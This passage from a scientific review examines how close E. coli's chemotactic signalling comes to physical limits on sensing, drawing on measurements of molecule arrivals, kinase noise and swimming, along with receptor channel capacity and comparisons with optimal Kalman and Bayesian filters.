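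Both calculations leave out the noise of the cell's own proteins, which may be the larger problem for E. coli. In the published version of their paper, Mora and Wingreen call the fluctuations caused by the random addition and removal of methyl groups "dominant". If they are right, capturing more molecules would do little to improve the cell's estimate.

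## How much of the available information the cell's signalling carries

Mora and Wingreen suspected that the cell's own chemistry is noisier than the arrival of molecules. Testing this requires expressing both kinds of noise in the same units. Mattingly and colleagues did this by estimating the sensing ratio, which is the information rate in kinase activity divided by the rate in molecule arrivals. In very shallow gradients, the ratio was at most about 1/70. The Nature Physics version is titled *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026).

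### Why the present rate of change matters

To decide whether to keep running, a cell needs to know whether it is currently heading up or down the gradient. Even exact knowledge of the surrounding concentration would not tell it this. In a steady gradient, the signal s = g·vₓ does, because it is positive when the cell is moving up and negative when it is moving down. Earlier values of s help only if they improve the estimate of the present one, since each tumble makes the old heading less relevant. In 2021, the same group showed theoretically that climbing speed in shallow gradients depends on information about the present value of s. Other information about the concentration does not help the cell climb.

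Only a small part of the information in kinase activity is useless information about past signals, even though adaptation takes several seconds and the kinase is still responding to signals from several runs ago. In their supplement, Mattingly and colleagues derive a formula for the share of the kinase's information about all signals, past and present, that concerns the present one. With the values measured at 1 micromolar, the formula gives about 75 to 90 per cent, depending on how quickly the kinase responds.

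### The two information rates

The model sensor for the physical limit is a circular patch 60 nanometres in radius, about the assumed size of the receptor array, and it absorbs every molecule that reaches it. At 1 micromolar aspartate, molecules arrive at a rate r0 of about 120,000 per second. The signal depends on the cell's velocity along the gradient, which has variance σ² and stays correlated with itself for a time τ.

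An ideal observer sees the whole record of arrivals and keeps the best possible running estimate of s. Let ρ² be the fraction of the variance of s for which this estimate accounts. The observer's knowledge of the present signal stays constant on average, so new information must come in exactly as fast as old information goes out of date. And it does go out of date, because the cell keeps turning: an estimate made now accounts for only ρ²·exp(−2t/τ) of the variance of the signal a time t later. If signal and noise both follow Gaussian distributions, the information in the estimate is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and its rate of decay at t = 0 is

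information rate = (1/τ)·ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

The result is in natural units, and dividing by 0.69 converts it to bits per second. When the signal is weak, ρ² equals γr/4, so the physical limit is

information rate in arrivals = γr/(4τ), with γr = 2·r0·g²·σ²·τ³.

The quantity γr is a signal-to-noise ratio that rises with the number of molecules and with the variance of the signal, g²σ². The cube of τ appears for the same reasons as the cube of the measuring time in Mora and Wingreen's limit.

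Kinase activity adds internal noise. Let G be the gain per unit of log c, and let Dn describe how fast the activity wanders when the concentration is constant, so that over short times the variance of the change grows by 2Dn per second. The signal-to-noise ratio of the kinase is then γa = G²·g²·σ²·τ/Dn, and

information rate in kinase activity = γr/(4τ) · 1/(1 + √(γr/γa))².

The last factor is the sensing ratio. Without internal noise, γa is infinite and the ratio is 1. When internal noise dominates, the ratio approaches γa/γr, which is the simpler form that Endres gives in his commentary. The steepness of the gradient and the swimming speed cancel, leaving

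γr/γa = 2·r0·Dn·τ²/G².

### Measuring swimming, response and noise

The formula uses τ, G and Dn, each from a different experiment. Mattingly and colleagues repeated all three experiments in aspartate at 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar. They chose aspartate because the pathway is more sensitive to it than to any other known attractant.

To measure how cells swim, they filmed cells in uniform solutions for 1,000 seconds at a time and tracked each one. Genetically identical cells differ in the fraction of time they spend running, so they analysed cells close to the median. The tracks from these cells totalled at least seven and a half hours at each concentration. At 1 micromolar, σ² was 146 square micrometres per second squared, which corresponds to a typical speed of 12 micrometres a second along any one axis, and τ was 1.19 seconds.

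The gain was measured in cells stuck to the floor of a microfluidic chamber, where the solution could be changed within about a tenth of a second. Each cell received ten small steps up in aspartate and ten small steps down, while FRET recorded its kinase activity. A large dose of attractant at the start gave the reading for zero activity, and removing another large dose at the end gave the reading for full activity. After a small step up, activity dropped quickly and then recovered with a time constant of 7.4 seconds.

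To measure the noise, the researchers kept similar cells at a constant concentration for about 20 minutes and took a reading every second. Kinase activity fluctuated even though nothing outside the cells was changing. At 1 micromolar, the fluctuations lasted 8.7 seconds and Dn was 0.00081 per second.

### The sensing ratio

At 1 micromolar the gain was 2.28, so

γr/γa = 2 × 120,000 × 0.00081 × 1.19²/2.28² ≈ 53.

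The square root is 7.3, and the sensing ratio is 1/8.3², or just under 0.015. Mattingly and colleagues report 0.014 ± 0.002. The simpler ratio γa/γr would give 0.019.

The next table adds the other two concentrations, 0.1 and 10 micromolar. Their ratios are estimates that combine the measured gains with the swimming and noise values from 1 micromolar, since those values changed little with concentration.

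| Aspartate (micromolar) | Arrivals per second | Gain | Sensing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 120,000 | 2.28 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1,200,000 | 2.51 | 0.002 |

The receptor model explains the peak at intermediate concentrations. The information in molecule arrivals grows in proportion to the concentration c, while the information in kinase activity grows roughly as the square of the gain. The model's gain is proportional to c/(c + K_I), where K_I is the dissociation constant of inactive receptors, so the sensing ratio varies approximately as c/(c + K_I)², which is largest at c = K_I. The gain rises with concentration well below K_I, where few receptors hold a molecule, and levels off well above it, where extra molecules improve the ideal observer's estimate but not the cell's. The fitted K_I was 0.81 micromolar, so the measurement at 1 micromolar lies almost at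 the peak.

The ratio also rises with the steepness of the gradient. The weak-signal formulas no longer hold once γr approaches 1, which at 1 micromolar happens at a little over 0.1 per millimetre. The supplement gives fuller expressions for this case, and with the values for 1 micromolar they yield:

| Gradient steepness (1/mm) | Arrivals (bits/s) | Kinase activity (bits/s) | Sensing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
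| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.00003 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

As the gradient steepens from 0.1 to 0.4 per millimetre, the information in kinase activity grows about fifteenfold, nearly in proportion to the square of the steepness, while the information in molecule arrivals grows less than fivefold. An ideal observer in a steep gradient already has a fair estimate of the signal, so a stronger signal adds less information. The cell's estimate is much poorer, so its information keeps growing at nearly the full rate. Mattingly and colleagues put the ratio of the information in kinase activity to that in arrivals at about 0.1 for the steepest of these gradients, and they stress that the cell does not count molecules more accurately there.

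The often-quoted figure of a hundredth is thus rounded and applies to very shallow gradients. In a gradient of 0.1 per millimetre at 1 micromolar, these expressions give about a twenty-fifth. They assume small, Gaussian signals, so the values for the steeper gradients are approximate. The conclusion that internal noise dominates does not depend on these details.

The size of the shortfall depends on which sensor counts as ideal. Mattingly and colleagues chose a lenient standard, and E. coli still falls far short of it. Their ideal sensor is a patch 60 nanometres in radius, which receives only about a fiftieth of the molecules that would reach a fully absorbing cell 1 micrometre in radius. Compared with that whole-cell sensor, the cell's ratio at 1 micromolar would fall to about 1 in 3,000. It would be about 1 in 250 compared with the receptor patch considered earlier, which has a radius of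 0.25 micrometres.

These values describe a typical cell, and some cells in a population might do much better. The experiments could not test this directly because they did not measure all the parameters in any single cell. Assuming that the swimming, response and noise parameters vary independently from cell to cell, the researchers estimated that a cell at the 95th percentile comes about five times closer to the limit than the typical one. Even that cell would capture less than a tenth of the available information in a very shallow gradient. The best cells could do better than this estimate if high gain tends to go with low noise in the same cell.

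Simulations by Mattingly and colleagues confirm that Berg and Purcell's test sets too high a standard for a single run. The test is equivalent to requiring γr > 16/3, but both ideal cells and E. coli-like cells climbed a gradient in which γr was only 0.15.

### Where the internal noise comes from

The measured fluctuations in kinase activity are large compared with the signal. At constant concentration, the activity has a standard deviation of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this variation is slow and therefore harmless, because a cell that compares successive seconds can ignore a drift that lasts a minute. The harmful fluctuations occur within about a second, while the cell is still on roughly the same heading.

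As a rough comparison, suppose that a cell swims straight up a gradient of 0.1 per millimetre at 20 micrometres a second, in 1 micromolar aspartate, and that we average its kinase activity over each of two successive seconds. Ignoring adaptation, the signal shifts the second average from the first by about 0.005. The random arrival of aspartate molecules typically shifts it by 0.009, and internal fluctuations by about 0.03. Mattingly and colleagues made a more complete comparison of the noise, frequency by frequency, and found that the slow internal fluctuations exceeded the noise passed on from arrivals at every frequency they could observe.

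Two studies in 2017 traced these fluctuations to their sources. In *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, Keegstra, Kamino and colleagues developed a FRET method that could follow dozens of single cells for long periods. Earlier FRET experiments had mostly pooled the light from hundreds or thousands of cells, which averages out the fluctuations of individual cells. The usual fluorescent labels require blue light, which damages the cells and acts as a repellent, so the researchers switched to yellow and red labels.

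Experiments found two sources of noise in the cell's signalling. One is the random activity of the adaptation enzymes. The other is the array of receptors and kinases, which fluctuates even in cells without those enzymes. Under some conditions, the array's fluctuations were strong enough to flip the kinase activity of a whole cell between two states.

Colin, Rosazza and colleagues used the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to separate the two sources of noise in *Multiple sources of slow activity fluctuations in a bacterial chemosensory network* (2017). For a system in thermal equilibrium, the theorem gives the size of the spontaneous fluctuations from the response to a small disturbance. Methylation consumes energy, so it can add fluctuations beyond the thermal ones. The receptors' thermal fluctuations were surprisingly large and contributed about as much noise as methylation. Mora and Wingreen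 were therefore right to look for the source of the noise inside the cell, but methylation explains only part of what they expected it to.

The thermal part probably reflects how strongly neighbouring receptors influence one another. The 2026 experiments by Keegstra and colleagues on mutant arrays, described earlier, placed this coupling close to a critical point. A summary, *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026), describes this as a balance between high gain and fast response. Strong coupling lets a few binding events shift many kinases, but it also lets chance changes spread between neighbours. Higher gain therefore does not necessarily provide more information, because the sensing ratio depends on G²/Dn and the noise may rise with the gain.

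### What the measurements leave out

FRET cannot resolve changes faster than about 0.3 seconds because CheY binds to CheZ slowly. Biochemical studies put the kinase's own response time at about a sixtieth of a second, but coupling within the array might slow it to roughly a third of a second. FRET measurements could not distinguish between these two response times.

Mattingly and colleagues filled this gap with assumptions that favour the cell. They assumed that the kinase responds instantaneously and to every molecule that reaches the patch. They also assumed the minimum fast noise, which consists of the noise in molecule arrivals that the kinase passes on and the tail of the slow fluctuations. Any further fast noise would lower the sensing ratio. One simplification disfavours the cell, because a sensor that cannot distinguish a new molecule from a returning one has a somewhat lower physical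 limit, and using that limit would raise the ratio by a modest factor.

The analysis also assumes that kinase activity responds in proportion to small signals and that its noise is Gaussian. Earlier single-cell recordings support this for cells with all their receptor types and a working adaptation system, but it would not hold for the mutants whose activity jumps between on and off. The "typical cell" also combines swimming data from the parent strain with FRET data from a derivative that has labelled CheY and CheZ and altered filaments that stick to glass.

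Bano, Mears and colleagues (2023), in *Flagellar dynamics reveal fluctuations and kinetic limit*, studied the noise another way, inferring fluctuations in the signalling network from the switching of flagella on single cells held in an optical trap. The drawback is that motors switch at random even when the level of phosphorylated CheY is constant, which is one reason Keegstra and colleagues used FRET in 2017. Endres raises a broader concern, that the case rests mainly on information theory, and calls for biochemically detailed simulations to test how robust the conclusions are. Mattingly and colleagues checked their formulas for ρ² against simulations, but those simulations share the theory's assumptions.

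### The case of Vibrio ordalii

In 2019, Brumley, Carrara and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the marine bacterium Vibrio ordalii. They fitted simulations of swimming cells to recordings of bacteria climbing changing gradients, and concluded from the fit that the accuracy of V. ordalii's chemical sensing is within a factor of about 6 of the physical limit.

Mattingly and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the way the earlier study set the limit. Its simulated cells made a new estimate of the signal every 0.1 seconds. The signal that V. ordalii encounters stays correlated for about 0.45 seconds, so an ideal observer could average over that longer period. Since the signal-to-noise ratio grows as the cube of the averaging time, the shorter window gives a physical limit that is too low by a factor of (0.45/0.1)³, or about 90, and the bacterium is correspondingly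 farther from the true limit.

The objection to the short window is sound, because a limit for an observer who starts again every 0.1 seconds does not apply to a cell that can average for longer. The figure of 90 is less certain because it comes only from the scaling rule, not from a new fit to the swimming data. The rule also applies fully only to weak signals, since the best averaging time for a strong signal is shorter than the correlation time. Because γr compares variances, a factor of 90 in γr is a factor of about 9.5 in the size of the error.

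The researchers measured the signalling itself in E. coli, but both sides of the V. ordalii debate argue from swimming behaviour and a model of how the cell uses its readings. It is therefore plausible but unproven that internal noise also limits V. ordalii.

### The capacity of the receptors

The information rate may be low because a receptor cluster, which is either active or inactive, is too coarse to convey more. In *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors*, Cui and Marzen (2026) calculated the cluster's channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information between the concentration and the cluster's state that any pattern of concentrations could produce. Because the cluster has only two states, its capacity cannot exceed one bit per reading. The calculation uses the standard receptor model with 15 to 19 receptors of two types, and applies to low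 concentrations and times too short for adaptation.

The most informative inputs turn out to be just two concentrations, zero and a saturating dose. At the saturating dose the cluster is practically always inactive. With no attractant it is active with probability p0. An active cluster therefore proves that attractant is absent, while an inactive one leaves some doubt. The capacity of this arrangement is

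C = log₂[1 + p0·(1 − p0)^((1 − p0)/p0)].

This gives 0.32 bits for p0 = 1/2 and 0.20 bits for p0 = 1/3, the highest and lowest values among the four published sets of parameters for normal cells.

All four sets come within 1 per cent of this ceiling, but this is not evidence that selection has optimised the receptor, because any cluster that attractant can switch off almost completely will reach its ceiling. The 16 mutants in the comparison come within 2 per cent of their own ceilings, including one without CheR whose capacity is only 0.025 bits. Many of the mutants also have a higher capacity than normal cells, close to one bit, because their clusters are almost always active without attractant. In a living cell, such constant activity would drive the motors towards continual tumbling, so a higher capacity in this sense does not mean better chemotaxis.

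Cui and Marzen turned the capacity into a limit on the information rate by assuming one reading every 0.22 seconds, the response time of the pathway. This gives normal cells a ceiling of 0.9 to 1.5 bits per second, whereas the measured rates in shallow gradients are around 0.01. Even at one reading per second, the ceiling would be 0.20 to 0.32 bits per second. Cui and Marzen assume that earlier readings never make the next one more informative, which they consider plausible but do not prove. Their calculation also covers a single cluster, while a cell has many, so the ceiling for a whole cell should be higher.

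Kinase activity carries little information because its responses to small concentration changes are hard to distinguish from its own fluctuations, not because the receptors are coarse. In a gradient of 0.1 per millimetre at 1 micromolar, the arriving molecules supply only about 0.07 bits per second about the signal, well below what even one receptor cluster could convey. The capacity calculation lets the concentration jump between zero and saturation, whereas a cell swimming straight up that gradient meets a change of 0.2 per cent each second.

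## The comparison of present with past as a noise filter

Internal noise hides most of the information that arriving molecules supply, but a cell could still make the best possible use of the rest. Engineers handle noisy data with a filter, a rule that weights past readings so that the noise tends to cancel and the signal remains. E. coli also weights its recent past, and several groups have compared its weighting with that of the optimal filter.

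### The response to a short pulse

Block, Segall and Berg measured the pattern in 1982 by giving single cells short pulses of attractant. Segall's thesis, *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation* (1985), reprints their paper. The researchers fixed each cell to glass by one flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell body instead of the filament, and recorded which way the body spun. An electric current drove aspartate or methylaspartate out of a pipette about 4 micrometres away for 20 to 100 milliseconds, and diffusion dispersed it within a fraction of a second. Because a motor switches direction at random, they averaged 172 records from nine cells to find the probability of counterclockwise rotation, the direction that produces runs.

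Before the pulse, this probability was 0.64. It peaked 0.4 seconds after the pulse, fell through its resting value at 1 second, reached a minimum at 1.5 seconds and returned to rest at about 4 seconds. The areas of the curve above and below the resting value were equal. A brief removal of aspartate, or a pulse of repellent, produced a similar curve, but inverted.

If stimuli are small enough for their effects to add, any history of concentration is equivalent to a series of pulses. The change in the motor's behaviour at time t is then

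response(t) = ∫ h(u)·x(t − u) du,

where x is the stimulus and h(u) is the pulse response after a delay u. The measured curve therefore shows how much weight the motor gives to what the cell met u seconds ago. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this with steps, ramps and oscillations, and found the responses consistent once they allowed for a threshold. The cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responds to the difference. Because the areas are equal, the two contributions cancel when the concentration is constant, so the motor's behaviour returns to its resting state.

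Experiments with mutants confirm that the negative lobe depends on methylation. Cells without CheR and CheB had a nearly normal first lobe but, on average, a much smaller negative one, and they failed to adapt within 12 seconds of a small step in concentration. They still spread through soft agar, less far than normal cells but farther than cells with no chemotaxis. This fits Soyer and Goldstein's simulations of cells that respond only to the absolute level of attractant. Mutants without working CheZ, the enzyme that removes phosphate from CheY, weighted concentrations over at least the past 40 seconds and could not climb gradients.

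Block, Segall and Berg inferred that the system is "optimally designed" to detect changes in concentration despite random fluctuations. They found it most sensitive to changes that repeat about every 4 seconds, close to the rhythm at which a swimming cell moves up and down a gradient. A much shorter memory would let in more noise, and a much longer one would keep readings from headings the cell has already abandoned. The memory should therefore last for seconds rather than milliseconds or minutes, but finding the best weighting within that range requires a model of the signal and the noise.

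### Smoothing before taking the difference

Comparing the present with the past amounts to taking a rough derivative, and derivatives amplify fast noise. If each reading of log c has an independent error of 0.01, the difference between two readings has an error of 0.014. The resulting error in the rate of change is 0.014 per second for readings one second apart, but 0.14 per second for readings a tenth of a second apart. Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of a fluctuation of frequency f by 2πf, so a fluctuation ten times as fast is amplified ten times as much. Smoothing the record first removes the fast noise, but too much smoothing also removes the signal.

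Norbert Wiener in the United States and Andrei Kolmogorov in the Soviet Union independently worked out the best compromise in the early 1940s. Hathcock, Sheehy and colleagues (2016) recount in *Noise Filtering and Prediction in Biological Signaling Networks* that Wiener was trying to aim anti-aircraft guns at planes whose recorded positions contained errors. The Wiener-Kolmogorov filter weights past readings to minimise the average squared difference between the estimate and the true signal. The weights depend on how strongly the signal and the noise fluctuate at each frequency. Kalman and Bucy later developed a version that updates a running estimate with each new reading, and engineers used it to navigate the Apollo spacecraft.

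A small example shows how the Kalman filter works. A hidden quantity takes a random step each second, with variance Q, and an instrument then reads it with an error of variance V. Let P be the variance of the observer's error just before a reading. The best new estimate moves from the old one towards the reading by a fraction w = P/(P + V), which leaves an error of variance PV/(P + V). The next step adds Q. Once the filter has settled down, P is the same before every reading, so

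P = PV/(P + V) + Q, or P² − QP − QV = 0.

With Q = 1 and V = 2, this gives P = 2 and w = 1/2. The latest reading has a weight of 1/2 in the estimate, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The estimate's error variance is 1, compared with 2 for a single reading. With noisier readings, V = 12, w falls to 1/4 and the filter averages over a longer past.

These weights are all positive because the filter estimates a level. To track changes in the level, the observer can subtract each estimate from the next. With w = 1/2, the difference gives the latest reading a weight of +1/2 and the earlier ones −1/4, −1/8, −1/16 and so on. The negative weights sum to −1/2, so the positive and negative parts have equal areas, as in the bacterium's pulse response. The bacterium's positive lobe lasts a second instead of a single reading because its signalling pathway smooths the result further.

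Any smoothed comparison therefore produces two lobes of equal area, whether or not its timing is optimal. The lobes can also follow from quite different premises. In *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise*, Clark and Grant (2005) derived a closely matching curve from two measures of how well cells move and gather.

### Predicting the averaging time

Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, used the Kalman filter to calculate how long the cell should average. In their model, a cell swims through a linear gradient while Brownian rotation disturbs its heading. They treated the disturbances at different moments as independent, so the concentration around the cell follows a random walk, like the hidden quantity in the example. The noise comes from the random binding of attractant to receptors.

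The optimal filter for this model passes slow changes in concentration and progressively suppresses those faster than a cutoff frequency k. The averaging time is roughly 1/k. In a simplified version of the model that ignores the delay in binding,

k = √(Q/V),

where Q and V now measure the strength of the concentration's random walk and of the noise. More binding noise calls for a longer average. Faster Brownian rotation calls for a shorter one, because old readings go out of date sooner.

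Andrews and colleagues also simulated swimming cells with different cutoffs, 500 runs for each, in a gradient that rose by 0.2 micromolar per micrometre.

| Cutoff (radians per second) | Averaging time (s) | Distance climbed in 80 s (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | about 90 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 213 |
| 3.4 | 0.29 | 249 |
| 7.0 | 0.14 | 169 |
| 14 | 0.07 | about 70 |

Changing the noise or the Brownian rotation moved the best cutoff for climbing in the same direction as the best cutoff for estimation. Averaging for four times the best time reduced the distance climbed by about 14 per cent, while averaging for half the best time reduced it by about a third.

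To compare the theory with real cells, Andrews and colleagues took the pulse responses from 1982 and removed the effects of the differencing and the steps after the kinase. The remaining filter's cutoff matched the optimal one reasonably well, but only for a particular choice of environment. In their example, the background is 1 micromolar and the gradient is 1.5 micromolar per micrometre, so a cell swimming up it for one second would go from 1 to 31 micromolar. Over a range of backgrounds, their model of the cell matched the optimum where the gradient grew with the background at a rate of 0.184 per micrometre. They concluded that E. coli is tuned to environments with a constant relative gradient.

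In the units used here, that relative gradient is 184 per millimetre, more than 400 times as steep as the steepest in which Mattingly and colleagues estimated the information rates. The agreement is also a weak test. The optimal cutoff rises steadily with the gradient, so almost any averaging time is optimal in some gradient, and the comparison is informative only if we check whether cells live in the one that fits. That gradient may be so steep because the noise term is too large. Q grows as the square of the steepness, so a gradient a thousand times shallower would have the same optimal cutoff if the noise variance were a million times smaller.

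Andrews and colleagues left out arrival noise, which they estimated to be far smaller than binding noise, and did not ask what gain would be optimal. They also made predictions that do not depend on finding a matching gradient. Cells with altered amounts of CheR or CheB should climb less well than normal cells, and larger cells, which Brownian motion turns more slowly, should average for longer.

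### Inferring the direction of travel

The Kalman filter in that model estimates a concentration, which the cell must then differentiate. In *Connection between the Bacterial Chemotactic Network and Optimal Filtering*, Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021) instead asked how a cell should infer whether it is moving up or down the gradient. They found that the exact solution has the same form as the standard receptor model.

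The model cell swims along a line at speed v and reverses at random, at rate r in each direction. The concentration c rises exponentially along the line with steepness g, so log c changes at a rate of +gv when the cell heads up the gradient and −gv when it heads down. The sensor's output, y, is log c plus an error that follows a random walk, with variance growing by η per second. Let Z be the probability that the cell is now heading down, given the whole record of y.

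Z changes for two reasons. The cell may have reversed since the last evidence came in, so without new evidence Z drifts back towards 1/2. And a rise in y makes a downward heading less likely. Bayes's rule, which gives the exact way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

dZ/dt = −R(Z − 1/2) − K·Z(1 − Z)·dy/dt, with R = 2r and K = 2gv/η.

R is the rate at which the observer should forget. K is the weight the observer should give new evidence, which is large when the gradient is steep and the noise is low. Because of the factor Z(1 − Z), evidence shifts the probability most when the observer is undecided.

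The equation becomes simpler in terms of the log-odds of heading up, θ = log[(1 − Z)/Z]. This is zero when both directions are equally likely and positive when up is more likely. A small change Δy is exp(2gvΔy/η) times as probable on an upward heading as on a downward one, so it adds K·Δy to the log-odds whatever the observer believed before. Substituting θ for Z gives

dθ/dt = K·dy/dt − R·sinh θ.

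The function sinh θ = (e^θ − e^−θ)/2 is close to θ near zero and grows exponentially further out, so a strong belief fades faster than a weak one.

The single-cell measurements at 1 micromolar aspartate give η = 2Dn/G² ≈ 0.0003 per second, where dividing the internal noise by the square of the gain expresses it as noise in log c. In a gradient of 0.1 per millimetre, K is then about 13. If y rises by 0.02 in one second, which would be mostly noise, the log-odds increase by 0.26, and an observer who started undecided would put the probability of heading up the gradient at 56 per cent.

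To reach the receptor model, Nakamura and Kobayashi added up the changes in θ over time:

θ = K·y − q + constant, with dq/dt = R·sinh θ and Z = 1/(1 + exp(θ)).

The standard model described earlier is

f = N·log c − N·μ(m), with a = 1/(1 + exp(f)),

and the two sets of equations correspond term by term.

| Optimal filter | Receptor model |
|---|---|
| Probability of heading down, Z | Kinase activity, a |
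| Log-odds of heading up, θ | Free-energy difference, f |
| Weight of new evidence, K | Number of receptor pairs that switch together, N |
| Accumulated prediction, q | Methylation term, N·μ(m) |

The term q represents the observer's prior knowledge that no heading lasts. While the observer believes that the cell is heading up, q grows and pulls the log-odds back to zero. Methylation has the same effect in the cell by restoring kinase activity after a rise in attractant. High activity corresponds to a probable downward heading, when the cell should tumble.

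The correspondence is exact only for the equations without their noise terms, and it depends on the kind of noise assumed. An error that drifts randomly over time resembles the slow fluctuations inside the cell, and Nakamura and Kobayashi note that it can roughly represent methylation noise. Arrival noise differs because its errors at separate moments are independent. An observer limited by arrival noise would have to estimate the concentration as well as the direction, so a single log-odds variable would not be enough.

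### The adaptation curve and the forgetting rate

The receptor model requires only that methylation slow down as kinase activity rises, whereas the filter predicts a specific curve for methylation rate against activity. Other researchers had already measured this curve with FRET by exposing cells to steadily changing concentrations, so Nakamura and Kobayashi could compare the predicted curve with the measured one.

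One difference was obvious from the start. The filter's resting point is Z = 1/2, but the kinase rests at an activity of about 0.3. They therefore added a constant to the log-odds, which makes activity a distorted copy of the probability. The predicted curve becomes

dm/dt = (R/κ)·sinh(f − f₀),

where f₀ is the resting value of f and κ converts methylation into log-odds. They adjusted two numbers, R/κ and f₀, and the best fit had R/κ = 0.0022 per second and a resting activity of 0.32.

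The fitted curve follows the measurements closely. It is shallow around half activity, where dm/dt is about −0.002 per second, and then drops to about −0.02 at an activity of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.95. The straight-line rule of Mello and colleagues cannot produce this steep drop. Biochemists suspect that the drop occurs because active CheA phosphorylates CheB, which speeds up the removal of methyl groups. The drop also makes sense for a filter, because a strong belief should fade quickly given that the cell may have turned.

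This is a better test than matching a single averaging time, because a whole curve has to be fitted with two adjustable parameters. But the curve is steep only at activities close to 1, where the observer would be almost certain of heading down the gradient. In shallow gradients the evidence is too weak for such certainty, and the activity stays near its resting point, where any smooth curve is almost straight. If selection for good filtering produced the steep part, it must have acted in gradients steep enough to push the activity close to 1.

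*Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis* (2021), a follow-up by the same two researchers, omits the added constant. When the tumble rate depends on the cell's belief, the predicted curve becomes asymmetric, like the measured one, but it still crosses zero at 1/2 instead of near 0.3. The new fit has three free parameters instead of two. One of them, the reference tumble rate, has a fitted value of 0.023 per second, or one tumble every 43 seconds, while real cells tumble about once a second.

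The original fit has the same difficulty. Nakamura and Kobayashi extracted the forgetting rate R from R/κ using a published estimate of κ, about 12, and obtained 0.026 per second. They used tumbling measurements to estimate the optimal rate, which is twice the rate at which cells reverse, as 0.3 to 1 per second. The fitted cell therefore remembers for about 38 seconds, while the optimum is 1 to 3 seconds.

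In a weak gradient, a filter that forgets at x times the optimal rate achieves a fraction 4x/(1 + x)² of the best accuracy, where accuracy is the share of the variance in heading that the filter explains. With R = 0.026 per second, this fraction is between 10 and 30 per cent. The estimate assumes that the cell acts directly on its current kinase activity. Later stages could partly correct for the long memory by reweighting the record.

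Nakamura and Kobayashi offer three explanations. One is that laboratory measurements may overstate how often wild cells tumble, because cells tumble less in polymer solutions and soft agar than in ordinary liquid. Fewer tumbles would lower the optimal forgetting rate, but in water Brownian rotation limits how far it can fall. With the rotational diffusion coefficient that Andrews and colleagues used, 0.16 radians squared per second, this rotation alone randomizes a cell's heading in about 3 seconds, so even a cell that never tumbled should forget at about 0.3 per second, unless the surroundings also slowed its rotation.

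They also suggest that R itself may be too low. Their value of κ assumes that N is 6, and estimates of N between 15 and 20 would raise R to between 0.065 and 0.09. Other experiments that do not rely on N gave an R of 0.079 to 0.11. The later single-cell recordings support this explanation. Kinase activity recovered from a small step with a time constant of 7.4 seconds, which gives R = 0.14. The heading persisted for 1.19 seconds, which gives an optimal R of 0.84. R is then about a sixth of its optimum, and the accuracy is about half of the best possible.

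Temperature could narrow the gap further. Nakamura and Kobayashi cite evidence that adaptation speeds up several-fold when the temperature rises by 10 °C. In Block, Segall and Berg's experiments at 32 °C, the negative lobe faded within about 4 seconds, much faster than a 38-second memory would allow.

Their remaining explanation is that evolution may have optimised the network's structure but not its rates. This would explain any mismatch, so accepting it means giving up most of what the comparison could have taught us.

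### Form, parameters and accuracy

A cell can match an optimal filter in the form of its equations, the values of its parameters, or the accuracy of its estimates, and matching in one respect does not imply matching in another. In their paper, Nakamura and Kobayashi limit their main claim to inferring a binary direction in an exponential gradient. The University of Tokyo's press release about the work, *E. Coli Calculus*, makes the broader claim that the sensory network is optimal.

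Part of the match in form would arise without selection for good inference. The curve 1/(1 + exp(f)) describes any molecule that switches between two states in thermal equilibrium. The same expression gives the probability of one of two hypotheses, because both calculations divide one exponential by the sum of two. The logarithm of concentration appears in the biochemical model because of the physics of binding, and in the inference model because the gradient is assumed to be exponential. Any slow negative feedback that restores a fixed activity will resemble the prediction term. Of the features that match, the shape of the adaptation curve could most easily have differed.

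The optimal K is proportional to the steepness of the gradient, so a fixed N can match it only in some environments. With the noise measured at 1 micromolar, the optimal K is 1.3 in a gradient of 0.01 per millimetre, about 13 at 0.1 and 130 at 1. N, estimated from the same group's measurements, is 14. The receptors therefore seem to suit gradients of roughly 0.1 per millimetre, a far more plausible environment than the one Andrews and colleagues found. This is only a rough check, because the noise estimate comes from cells that already have that N.

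A fixed N might still work tolerably elsewhere. Nakamura and Kobayashi simulated filters with the wrong K and found that their errors still fell when the gradient steepened or the noise dropped. A small K performed moderately well across most conditions, while a large K did much better when the signal was clear and worse when it was poor. They suggest that variation in N between cells could spread this risk across a population.

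Neither kind of match determines accuracy, because the filter is optimal only for a given noise strength. The low sensing ratio implies that the noise in E. coli is strong. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) assumes that the cell filters optimally and sets the noise so that the model reproduces the small information rate measured in shallow gradients. With that noise, even an optimal filter in the model gives the cell only about 0.4 bits of information about its direction in a steep gradient of 2 per millimetre, where certainty would be 1 bit.

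The theory also treats the filter as noiseless. In E. coli, however, methylation serves as the memory and, according to Colin and colleagues, produces about half of the slow noise. Changing the speed of adaptation would change the noise as well as the averaging time. The best filter for a fixed amount of noise may therefore not be the best one a cell can build, particularly when proteins and energy are limited.

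## When to tumble, as a decision problem

Even if E. coli knew its heading exactly, it would still have to choose between two actions. It can keep swimming, or it can tumble, stopping briefly and then setting off in a direction it does not choose. Decision theorists call this a partially observed problem, in which an agent acts on noisy evidence about a hidden state and its actions change that state. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible record of evidence. The best policy depends on how good the evidence is, how heavily control is penalized, and what the cell's goal is.

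### The best policy with good information

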